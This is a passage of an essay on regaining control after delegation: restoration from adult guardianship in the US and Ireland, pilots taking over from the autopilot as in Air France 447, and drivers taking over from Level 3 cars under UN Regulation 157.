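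JLARC thought most adults under guardianship were unlikely to improve enough to regain their rights. Someone with advancing dementia probably never will, and the guardianship isn't the cause. But JLARC also found that nearly half of Virginia's roughly 12,000 adults under guardianship were under 45. If 1% of the 12,000 could have managed without a guardian, that would be 120 people, four times as many as the courts released in those two and a half years.

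The United States still has no national count of adults under guardianship. The usual estimate is 1.3 million, but it rests on data from only some states. The Legal Services Corporation's *Adult Guardianship* (September 2025) announced a project to track cases. Its list of unanswered questions includes how long guardianships last and how they end.

### People who never petition

Court files contain almost no information about people who never file a petition. The experts consulted for the 2017 study thought that some do not know they can ask, some ask the court and get no response, and some ask their guardian, who refuses to help. Finding out how many of them could manage alone would require reviewing everyone under guardianship, including those who have not asked.

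Since April 2023, Irish law has required a review of every adult *ward of court*, the Irish equivalent of a person under guardianship, within three years. Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015* gives the results up to the end of January 2026. Of 326 people discharged, 35 (about one in nine) had capacity and needed no formal arrangement, 31 could decide together with a co-decision-maker, and 260 needed a representative to decide for them.

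That share might not hold for the remaining wards, and it will fall if the most capable people left first. But some of the 260 may have been able to do more than the court recognised. Ireland's Supreme Court has since found that the High Court misapplied the law when it appointed a representative for one young woman, as reported in Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*. Still, the Irish figures are the best evidence here that a system of this kind can keep people in it who would pass its test.

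The reviews went slowly, and 1,472 of the original 2,173 adult wards remained three months before the deadline of 26 April 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *Funds and unfamiliarity are key wardship worries* reports that the National Disability Authority, a state advisory body, found the process "resource-intensive and lengthy" and demand lower than expected. The Law Society's *1,469 wards of court remain despite looming deadline* reports that the president of the High Court objected to forcing people out of wardship, calling it incongruous to "force people to restore their autonomy".

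He has a point about people who are content as they are. But fewer than a quarter of wards' representatives had applied for a discharge, and a representative's failure to apply is weak evidence of what the ward wants. Parliament eventually kept the deadline but let the High Court grant more time in individual cases, as the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2026) explains.

### Remedies and what they achieve

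A guaranteed lawyer would have removed Clouse's main obstacle. Twelve states require courts to appoint one for a person seeking restoration. Since many uncontested petitions succeed without a lawyer, the guarantee probably matters most when a guardian objects or the person cannot start the process alone. Under the American Bar Association's rules, lawyers are supposed to pursue what the client wants but may take protective action if the client risks substantial harm, so a lawyer who privately thinks the guardianship should continue may not argue hard against it.

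A right to a lawyer also helps people less when they have to ask for one. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* makes this objection to an Alaska bill that would end automatic appointment for people who face a new guardianship and cannot afford a lawyer. The coalition relies on a 2024 study from Maine, which is also about new guardianships and so gives only indirect evidence about ending an existing one.

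Periodic review helps people who never file anything. California reviews each case after a year and then at least every two years. Connecticut also reviews after a year, then at least every three years, while New Mexico allows ten years between reviews. Virginia's JLARC recommended a first review within a year and later ones at least every three years, unless the judge finds further reviews unnecessary or impracticable. It expected little extra work for the courts because guardianship cases made up 0.6% of circuit court filings in 2019.

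There is little evidence on whether reviews lead to more restorations, but their effect must depend largely on what the judge looks at. The cheapest reviews rely on the guardian's annual report. Teaster and Shealy (2023), in *Applying a Bill of Rights for People Under Guardianship in Rural Areas*, studied every new adult guardianship in one Virginia jurisdiction over three years and found that no guardian reported any improvement in the person's mental or physical health. The reports may have been accurate, because dementia and intellectual disability were the most common conditions. But a judge who read nothing else would have had no reason to restore anyone's rights. In a fuller review, the court sends an investigator to meet the person and orders a new clinical evaluation.

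Limited orders work earlier, by leaving the person some decisions to make, which keeps the practice share in the skill-decay model above zero. They also produce evidence, since someone who controls her own spending money has bank statements to show a judge. Judges sometimes write broad orders so the family won't have to return to court as an illness progresses, because each return can mean paying two lawyers and an examiner out of the person's estate. A broad order makes some sense for an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, but much less for a 20-year-old who is still learning to manage money.

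*Supported decision-making*, in which a person chooses advisers but makes the final decisions herself, changes the exit condition. Jamie Beck, who has a mild intellectual disability, came under guardianship in Indiana at 19, after her parents died, and spent a year in a nursing home. The guardianship lasted eight years, continuing even after she had shown that she could live independently and support herself. In 2018 a judge ended it, and the court helped her put together a group of advisers she trusted. She did not have to prove that she could handle every decision alone, which few people without disabilities could prove either. Jenny Hatch's case in Virginia also supports the principle that a guardianship can end if the person has enough support, even if she still meets the legal definition of incapacity.

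Courts may not use alternatives to guardianship even when the law favours them. Minnesota required courts to treat guardianship as a last resort, but four years later the number of people under guardianship had risen, according to the Star Tribune. New appointments grew among people over 65 and stayed level or fell slightly among younger groups, so an ageing population may explain much of the increase.

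### The risk of exploitation

Making restoration easier will expose some people to relatives, new friends or salesmen who want their money. A guardian who opposes a petition may sincerely believe that the person still needs protection from such people. Limits on repeated petitions have a similar purpose, since someone who wants a person's estate may encourage them to keep filing hopeless petitions. Governments also take the broader concern seriously. In August 2026 Ireland told a UN committee that it would keep the power to have others decide for disabled people when "necessary", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026).

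However, guardians can also be the exploiters. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office described 20 guardians who had improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people, but it could not determine how common such cases were. A. Frank Johns, a scholar of elder law, examined 22 projects, studies and conferences from 1961 to 1996 and found none that clearly showed guardianship leading to good outcomes for the people under it. Comparing people who regained their rights with similar people who did not would be most useful, but court files usually end with the judge's order, so they do not show how anyone fared afterwards.

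The danger is greatest for someone with a large estate and failing judgement, who could quickly lose money she can never earn back. But a court does not have to restore all her rights at once. It could let her decide where to live, whom to see and what treatment to accept, and keep a limited order over her investments. Most of the people in the four-state study had little to steal, and many people like them could manage with much less than a guardian. A *representative payee*, for example, handles only a person's Social Security benefits. Someone with a payee would make her other decisions herself and, within a year or two, have a record of them to show a judge.

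## Airline pilots taking over from the autopilot

An airline pilot doesn't have to convince anybody before taking control, whereas Nicholas Clouse had to get a court to end his guardianship before he could run his own life. When the autopilot can no longer fly the aircraft, it disconnects, a warning sounds, and the pilots have control whether or not they are ready.

The pilots are the delegator and the autopilot is the delegate. Pilots can normally switch the autopilot off whenever they like, and when it fails they get control back at once. So the exit condition has no capability threshold, and nothing blocks it in the formal sense. But the pilots may still lack working control after the autopilot disconnects.

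### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of how people lose working control. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but included some examples from the cockpit.

In "Ironies of Automation," Lisanne Bainbridge describes designers who consider the human operator unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. They cannot automate tasks they don't know how to specify, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of them, including taking over when something unusual goes wrong. Because the machine now does the routine work, the operator no longer gets the practice that work provided.

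Physical skill deteriorates without practice, especially the sense of how much to move a control and when. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots in one direction and then the other. The unpracticed operator also has trouble telling whether these swings come from the original fault or from his own corrections.

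Automation weakens operators' knowledge because people recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who responds to an alarm has to act without that preparation. Automation leaves him less skilled and busier when he needs the reverse, since something is probably already wrong.

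Watching the autopilot does not keep a pilot ready to take over. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making pilots keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A computer may also weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, in which case nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

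Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor an automated plant have usually run it by hand, so the plant depends for a while on skills their successors will never acquire. She knew of one plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training.

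The paper is a review and reports no original experiments. Its reasoning is strong, but how fast each kind of skill fades has to be measured.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

On the evening of 31 May 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the flight from recorders that lay on the Atlantic seabed for 23 months.

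Just after 2:00 Universal Time, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the other had 6,547. The aircraft was on autopilot at 35,000 feet, in slight turbulence near the top of a cloud layer.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the computers had detected conflicting readings. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

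The pilot flying said "I have the controls". The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected by moving the sidestick from side to side, almost to its limits. He also pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague said "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but neither man called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which gives pilots the pitch and thrust to use when they cannot trust their speed readings.

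The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The second copilot noticed and asked his colleague several times to descend, without giving him a pitch or altitude to aim for. The nose came down to about 6 degrees, and the second copilot went back to working out the fault.

Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up again. About 15 seconds later, all the speed displays were working. The original fault had lasted only about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling near 38,000 feet.

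The captain returned just over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose still raised and its wings meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. At about this point the stall warning stopped, because the computers treat the angle readings as invalid when the measured speed falls below 60 knots. When the pilot flying later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. None of the three men identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

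### What the crew were missing

In the first half-minute, the pilot flying resembled Bainbridge's operator, who overcorrects and then has to fight his own corrections. But he had hardly had a chance to learn the skill he needed, so his problem was probably not that he had lost it. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, and they could not learn it on ordinary flights, because airliners normally cruise on autopilot and the rules for closely spaced cruising levels require automatic altitude-keeping. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is wider, and they knew in advance what was coming.

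In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours, 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes during each take-off and landing, an invented but plausible figure, his practice share in the earlier model of skill decay would be under 0.01, or less than 1% of his flying time. None of that practice would have been at cruising altitude.

This explanation fits the captain less well. He had nearly 11,000 flying hours, had qualified on more than a dozen types of propeller aircraft, and had held instructor ratings, yet he did not recognise the stall either. He had not seen the situation develop, and he walked in while alarms were starting and stopping and his two colleagues could not explain what had happened. Bainbridge's point that operators need time to build a picture of the process explains his failure better than any loss of skill.

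The BEA studied cases in which other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without crashing. It found that these crews never carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and that almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. So the confusion on flight 447 was fairly typical. The investigators thought surprise could explain the pilot's first pull on the stick, but could not establish why he kept pulling.

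The exit condition set no threshold for the crew's capability, and nobody tested their readiness at the moment of takeover, although safety depended on it. The people who certified the aircraft had assumed that pilots would be ready. They classed a total loss of airspeed readings as "major", one step below "hazardous", because they expected pilots to steady the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the fault. The pilots of flight 447 did neither.

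The aircraft also had something close to a fallback state, although it could not pull over like a car. Even in the degraded mode, its computers kept it nearly level in pitch if the pilot made no pitch inputs, and the turbulence required only moderate corrections in roll. A clear message that the airspeed was unreliable might have given the crew the minute they needed, but the cockpit displays showed a series of secondary faults instead.

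### The trial of Airbus and Air France

Both companies were acquitted in 2023, but on 21 May 2026 the Paris court of appeal convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) sets out what each company did wrong. Air France had not trained its crews suitably for this failure, and had learnt too little from similar incidents its pilots had in 2008 and 2009. Airbus had underestimated the danger, delayed informing airlines, and designed a display that did not explain the origin of the fault. It had also not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident. The court held that each fault had contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty.

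The presiding judge said that the pilots "went as far as their abilities allowed", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) describes a gulf between this view and the investigators' focus on the crew. The two views are closer on training, since the BEA, whose job excludes assigning blame, also listed the absence of high-altitude training among the factors that explained the accident.

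Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) objects that the conviction contradicts both the acquittal and an earlier decision by investigating judges to dismiss the case. If the conviction stands, it will support the principle that the companies that build and run an automated system must also keep people able to take over from it.

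### Which skills fade

One accident cannot show how well pilots in general keep their skills. Three simulator studies offer better evidence, though they do not entirely agree.

Ebbatson and colleagues had 66 professional pilots fly an airliner simulator by hand (*The Relationship between Manual Handling Performance and Recent Flying Experience in Air Transport Pilots*, 2010). Pilots who had recently done more hand flying tended to control the aircraft better. This supports Bainbridge's claim that physical skill needs regular use.

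In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested hand-eye skill and thinking separately. They asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation each pilot could use, introduced failures, and asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised.

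The pilots had more trouble with the mental work that the automation usually did. Without the map display, some lost track of their position or of what they had to do next, and some failed to recognise that an instrument had broken. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills tend to stay once people have learnt them well, whereas cognitive skill requires a person to stop and think.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) was less reassuring about hand-eye skill. The study had 126 randomly selected airline pilots, both captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, fly an approach to landing by hand, using basic instruments without computed guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, followed the approach path less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

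These results may be compatible. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from the ideal path. A pilot could become noticeably less precise before becoming unsafe. Casner and colleagues could also have missed a modest decline because they studied only 16 pilots. Disuse probably makes hand flying less precise, and pilots who can still fly by hand may struggle to keep track of a flight or diagnose a fault.

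The earlier model of skill decay used a single number for skill, so it can't show that hand-eye and diagnostic skills decay at different rates. As an invented example, say hand-eye skill moves 2% of the way towards the practice share each year and diagnostic skill moves 20% of the way. With a practice share of 0.05, after five years hand-eye skill would be at 0.91, but diagnostic skill would have fallen to 0.36. An examiner who tested only how smoothly this pilot flew would conclude that he was ready to take over.

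None of these studies followed the same pilots over the years. There is no record of how well Casner's pilots once navigated without a map, so nobody can say how much of that ability they lost and how much they never had. The pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the mental tasks, so inattention may be part of the explanation. Long-haul and short-haul pilots differ in their aircraft and careers as well as in how much practice they get. Unlike the crew of flight 447, volunteers in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong.

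An internal Air France safety review, quoted by the BEA, found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly and that crews had lost general aeronautical knowledge. Government inspectors had not raised these concerns. They carried out about 80 inspections a year of an airline with 350,000 flights, and crews generally knew how to behave when an inspector was on board.

### Practice in the air and in the simulator

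Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift. She wrote that if managers found that laughable, they would have to provide simulator practice instead. Aviation regulators have encouraged hand flying but made simulator training compulsory.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued similar advice, but neither set a minimum amount. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was not well placed to know how often airline pilots flew manually, which made it hard for the agency to tell whether they did so often enough.

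Hand flying on passenger flights takes up much of one pilot's attention and gives the other more to monitor, so airlines sensibly prefer it in good weather and light traffic, which makes the practice easy. If Casner and colleagues are right, a hand-flown approach with the map display on mostly exercises the skill pilots retain best. Pilots would also need to practise working out their position and next steps without help, which is harder to justify with passengers on board. They also learn little about controlling an aircraft at 35,000 feet from hand flying near the ground.

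In both the US and Europe, recent-experience rules generally require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and three landings within the previous 90 days, and simulator sessions can count. The more experienced copilot of flight 447 had last landed an A330 on 9 March 2009, so he flew the outward leg to Rio to keep his qualification current. Meeting the rule did nothing to prepare him for what happened on the way back, because it does not require pilots to show that they can fly by hand in cruise or make sense of a dozen fault messages.

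In simulators, pilots can practise for situations that they can't practise on ordinary flights. The BEA recommended regular exercises in stall recovery, including at high altitude, and scenarios that surprise the crew. A 2013 US rule gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in full stalls, manual flight with unreliable airspeed, and recovery from upsets, which are unintended and dangerous attitudes or speeds. In Europe, similar training became part of airlines' recurrent programmes in 2016 and of training for new airline pilots from late 2019.

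These rules address the gaps that flight 447 exposed, but practising an expected failure may not prepare pilots for an unexpected one. All three of the flight's pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. In that exercise the airspeed readings disagreed, but without the rapid series of messages that appeared over the Atlantic.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013), eighteen airline pilots faced stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a simulator, sometimes as they had practised them in training and sometimes unexpectedly. They responded consistently to the familiar versions but much less so to the unexpected ones. In a small simulator study, Landman and colleagues (2018) later found that pilots who trained with unpredictable, varied scenarios coped better with a surprise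 than pilots who practised the same problems predictably.

Bainbridge recognized that instructors can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For a pilot, one such strategy is to hold a safe pitch and thrust before trying to work out what has gone wrong. It is easy to remember and would probably have saved flight 447 if the pilots could have carried it out under stress.

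### Whether the lost skill is worth its price

Airline flying has become far safer as pilots have handed over more of it. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated in *Airline Safety* that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, about a 39-fold improvement. Automation is not the only cause, since engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and collision warnings also improved. But returning to hand-flown ocean crossings because of flight 447 would be unreasonable.

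Automation can also help in an emergency. Bainbridge cited one study in which an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulation, although manual control had worked better for a single simple task. In another study, pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, presumably because they had more time to think. Taking the autopilot away to preserve their skill would have made them worse at handling those emergencies.

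Some loss of pilots' skill may be acceptable in return for the accidents that automation prevents. As an invented example, suppose hand-flown airliners would have 20 accidents in every ten million flights, automation prevents 16 of them, and better-practised pilots would have avoided two of the remaining four. Automation would be well worth using in this case, even though lost skill would cause half the accidents that still happen.

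However, airlines can keep the automation and still try to prevent those two accidents, so its safety record is a poor argument against practice. If an extra day a year in the simulator would prevent one of those accidents, airlines should weigh that accident against the cost of the simulator day, not against the 16 accidents that automation already prevents.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers and regulators have considered *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot would handle the cruise alone while the other rested. In 2025 EASA published a study it had commissioned from a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. The researchers concluded that nobody could yet show such flights to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. They worried that a lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill, that the pilots could not cross-check each other, and that a pilot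 who had just woken up might not think clearly.

Flight 447 crashed with two pilots in the cockpit, so a second pilot does not guarantee safety. But the second copilot noticed the climb, and the BEA judged that his instructions to descend, though imprecise, would have been enough in the short term if his colleague had followed them fully. The captain took more than a minute and a half to return. For a lone pilot facing the same failure, the continuous stall warning would have started after 46 seconds, long before a sleeping colleague could have reached the cockpit and understood the situation.

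Better automation might deal with iced-up probes by itself, as supporters of smaller crews can argue, and so remove one known reason for a sudden takeover. The remaining takeovers would be rarer and stranger, and pilots would have even less practice at them. Bainbridge's argument therefore gets stronger as the automation improves, until the system can reach safety without a pilot.

Some small aircraft can already land themselves in an emergency. In December 2025, a Garmin emergency system landed a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The two pilots on board were conscious but chose to leave it engaged. An airliner's system would have to handle many more kinds of failure, including the kind on flight 447, where the automation lost the data it needed to fly.

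## Drivers taking over from partly automated cars

A car can usually stop when its automation fails, unlike Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. Designers of partly automated cars rely heavily on being able to stop the car, because the person in the driving seat may be watching a film when they need to take over.

SAE, an engineering society, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the driver never has to take over while the car is in the conditions it was built for. According to the official text on Level 2 systems in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, only systems at Level 3 and above may let drivers disengage, because only they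 can handle every situation reasonably expected in the conditions they were built for.

The driver delegates control to the car, and the exit condition is that the driver can take over within seconds. Someone driving by hand always meets that condition, but someone reading a book does not, and buyers of a Level 3 car pay for the freedom to read. Pilots may lose manual skill over years, but even an experienced driver can lose track of the traffic within a minute.

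### How Regulation 157 arranges a takeover

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets out what a Level 3 motorway system must do to be approved. The first version took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation.

The driver has to switch the system on deliberately, with the seat belt fastened, on a road that bars pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. From then on, the car must detect at least two separate signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or a touch on the controls, each within the last 30 seconds. If it cannot detect two, it warns the driver, and within another 15 seconds it must issue a *transition demand*, the formal request to take over. It must also issue one if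 the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

These checks catch a driver who has fallen asleep or climbed into the back. They reveal little about whether the driver knows what is happening on the road, since people blink and move their heads while watching films.

When the need for a driver is predictable, as at a motorway exit, the car must issue a takeover demand early enough that it could still stop before the exit if nobody responded. When something unforeseen comes up, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and within four seconds it must become more insistent and include vibration. The car's own screens stop showing the film at once, but the driver may still be holding a phone or a book.

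Meanwhile the car keeps driving. It may slow down, and if a collision is imminent it must brake or swerve by itself. This is a strong advantage of Level 3 under Regulation 157, because preventing a crash two seconds away does not depend on a startled person.

The car holds the delegated control and also determines whether the driver has met the condition for taking it back. During a transition demand, the car gives up control once the driver has taken hold of the steering wheel and shows one sign of attention, such as looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors. A driver who is holding the wheel can also take over by steering firmly, braking or accelerating. The car may weaken or ignore such an input if it would cause an imminent collision, which in effect briefly denies the driver control. After giving up control, the car may continue to make small steering corrections and gradually phase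 them out.

If the driver does not respond, the car performs a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*. This may start no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began, or immediately if the car has a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights, brakes at no more than about 4 metres per second squared, and stops. The system then turns itself off, and the car will not move again until somebody drives it.

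### How long drivers need

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) studied drivers in the first minute after they took over from automated control. It analysed data from 37 people, each with more than ten years' driving experience, in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The automated car travelled along a gently curving motorway at about 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both drives, the driver then had control for at least a minute.

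For the first 10 seconds after the automation switched off, the drivers made few steering corrections. Between 10 and 15 seconds, their corrections increased sharply and the car's position in the lane varied much more. Their steering settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds. Bainbridge's out-of-practice plant operator overshoots similarly, but these people drove regularly, so the more likely cause was that they had stopped paying attention to the road.

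Drivers did better when the automation switched off on schedule. When it switched off because they had looked away, they took 15 to 20 seconds to turn their attention back to the road, and their gaze then wandered again until about 40 seconds. Drivers in this second drive were both surprised and inattentive, as Level 3 drivers may well be, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. The difference in lane drift between the two drives was also not statistically significant, so the time drivers took to settle is a firmer result than the benefit of a schedule.

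By the third switch-off, about half the drivers had learnt that watching the road kept the automation running. Watching the road would make them readier to take over, but a system that requires it is back at Level 2. Merat and colleagues did not consider regular switch-offs a practical way to keep drivers involved.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent, as before a planned exit. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to take over. According to Eureka's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the drivers were aged 20 to 52, the simulated speed was 70 mph, and taking over took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They took significantly longer when they had been reading. Their times were also much longer than in earlier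 research, which had concentrated on emergencies.

The slowest driver may have been able to take over faster. With no hazard ahead, drivers had little reason to rush, and some may have chosen to finish reading a paragraph before meeting the exit condition. The largest review of this research, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, supports this caution. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that people took over faster, on average, when the situation was more urgent. They called for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

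Zhang and colleagues also found shorter average takeover times among people who were not holding a device or doing a visual task, who had already taken over in the same experiment, or who received a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. Age had no consistent effect. Regulation 157 makes good use of the finding on warnings. It does much less about hand-held devices, because the car can switch off its own screen but not the driver's phone.

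### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

Most takeover experiments measure the time until the driver first acts, for example by grasping the wheel or pressing a pedal. A driver can do this before knowing which lane the car is in, how fast it is going, or whether anything is beside it. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that their meta-analysis covered how quickly people took over, not how well.

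The table compares the experiments with the regulation. The two stopping times assume that the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, starting after exactly ten seconds.

| Event | Seconds | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest takeover, Eriksson and Stanton | 1.9 | Request |
| Warning must have become more insistent | 4 | Request |
| Car may begin its minimum-risk manoeuvre | 10 | Request |
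| Car has stopped, from 60 km/h | 14 | Request |
| Car has stopped, from 130 km/h | 19 | Request |
| Slowest takeover, Eriksson and Stanton | 25.7 | Request |
| Steering settles, Merat and colleagues | 35–40 | Automation switching off |

The car would already have stopped by the time the slowest driver looked up. A stop like this may be safe, but it does not return control to the driver.

A driver who responds to a takeover demand too quickly may be in more danger than one who does not respond. Suppose the demand startles a woman who is reading. After two seconds she is holding the wheel and looking straight ahead, so the car hands her control. Because she has responded, the car will no longer perform the minimum-risk manoeuvre. If she behaves like the drivers in Leeds, her worst steering is still to come. Regulation 157 therefore protects drivers who fail to respond much better than those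 who respond before they are ready.

The Leeds figures probably exaggerate her problem somewhat, because they start from the moment the automation switched off, whereas a car that follows the regulation keeps driving during the takeover request. She could use those seconds to look around before touching the wheel, but a loud alarm that grows more insistent does not encourage her to.

### The drivers an average leaves out

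An average takeover time can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose two systems each give drivers 10 seconds to take over. With the first, nine out of ten drivers take 4 seconds and the tenth takes 24, for an average of 6 seconds. With the second, every driver takes 8 seconds. The first system has the better average, but one in ten of its drivers takes over too late.

Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread of takeover times rise together, so a long average is a sign that some drivers take much longer. But the average cannot show how many drivers miss a ten-second limit. Martens and Zhang add that the drivers who crash are outliers, and an average largely hides them.

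Rare failures matter when many people use a system. If 100,000 cars each required ten takeovers a month, and one in 10,000 went badly, there would be 100 bad takeovers a month. An experiment with 26 or 37 people would probably not include any.

The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton wanted designers to consider the full range of takeover times, not just the average. This would be easy for planned takeovers. At 130 km/h, a minute's notice means alerting the driver about 2.2 kilometres before the exit, which leaves time to finish reading a paragraph, check the mirrors and take the wheel. The car cannot give that much notice when a load has just fallen off a lorry.

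Some drivers therefore cannot meet the exit condition on some occasions, even though most people could probably take over within ten seconds. Those who need longer can drive well, and lack only the time to take in the traffic around them. They would not have needed that time if they had been driving all along.

### Stopping when nobody takes over

The minimum-risk manoeuvre takes the car to a *fallback state*, a safe stopping point that it can reach without a competent human. This is the best solution so far for cases where the driver has too little time to take over, because the car can avoid a crash even if the driver responds late or not at all. If the driver faints, an ordinary car may run off the road, whereas a Level 3 car in working order would detect the lack of response and stop.

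How safe the stop is depends on where it happens. In a traffic jam, a car that halts in its lane mostly just delays the slow cars behind it. On a clear motorway, stopping in lane is more dangerous, because a car approaching from behind at 130 km/h covers 36 metres a second. Regulation 157 therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre to try to reach the hard shoulder. If the road has no hard shoulder, or heavy traffic leaves no gap, the car stops in its own lane.

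The fallback is also weakest when the car itself has broken down. The regulation allows for a severe failure that leaves the system unable to meet its requirements, and then requires it only to aim for a safe transition back to the driver. The driver may therefore have the least time to take over when they are most needed.

Even if the car stops perfectly, the journey is unfinished. A driver who was merely slow to take over now has to start from a standstill and may have to join fast traffic from the hard shoulder, which can be harder than taking over a moving car. A driver who is ill or drunk cannot drive on.

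### Carmakers retreat from Level 3

The two main European sellers of Level 3 cars gave up the technology in 2026. Mercedes-Benz had won German approval for its Drive Pilot system at the end of 2021. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, drivers in Germany could watch a film or read a book while the system drove in slow traffic. It later worked at up to 95 km/h there, but only up to 40 mph in the United States, where WardsAuto reports that it was confined to California and Nevada. American drivers had ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, according to EVMagz.

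Mercedes left its Level 3 system out of the new S-Class it launched in January, and BMW dropped its own from the 7 Series in the spring. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW's system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in February 2025 but shelved it without ever selling it, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

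These companies mostly cited high costs and limited demand, and none publicly blamed unsafe takeovers. The market analyst S&P Global (2026) adds that BMW's system regularly deactivated, which disappointed customers. The retreat does not prove that drivers cannot take over in time.

Still, the takeover problem probably contributed to the cost. A carmaker that lets the driver look away takes on part of the responsibility for driving, so it has to test more rare situations and accept more legal risk. It also has to build a car that can handle itself safely if the driver fails to respond, which above 60 km/h includes changing lanes. The company therefore pays for much of what a Level 4 car needs, even though the driver still has to stay awake.

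BMW's replacement costs €1,450 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, as long as they keep watching the road. Drivers must therefore again do the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people did badly. The driver legally stays in control throughout and has no right to a ten-second warning, although a driver whose mind has wandered may in practice need some time to regain control.

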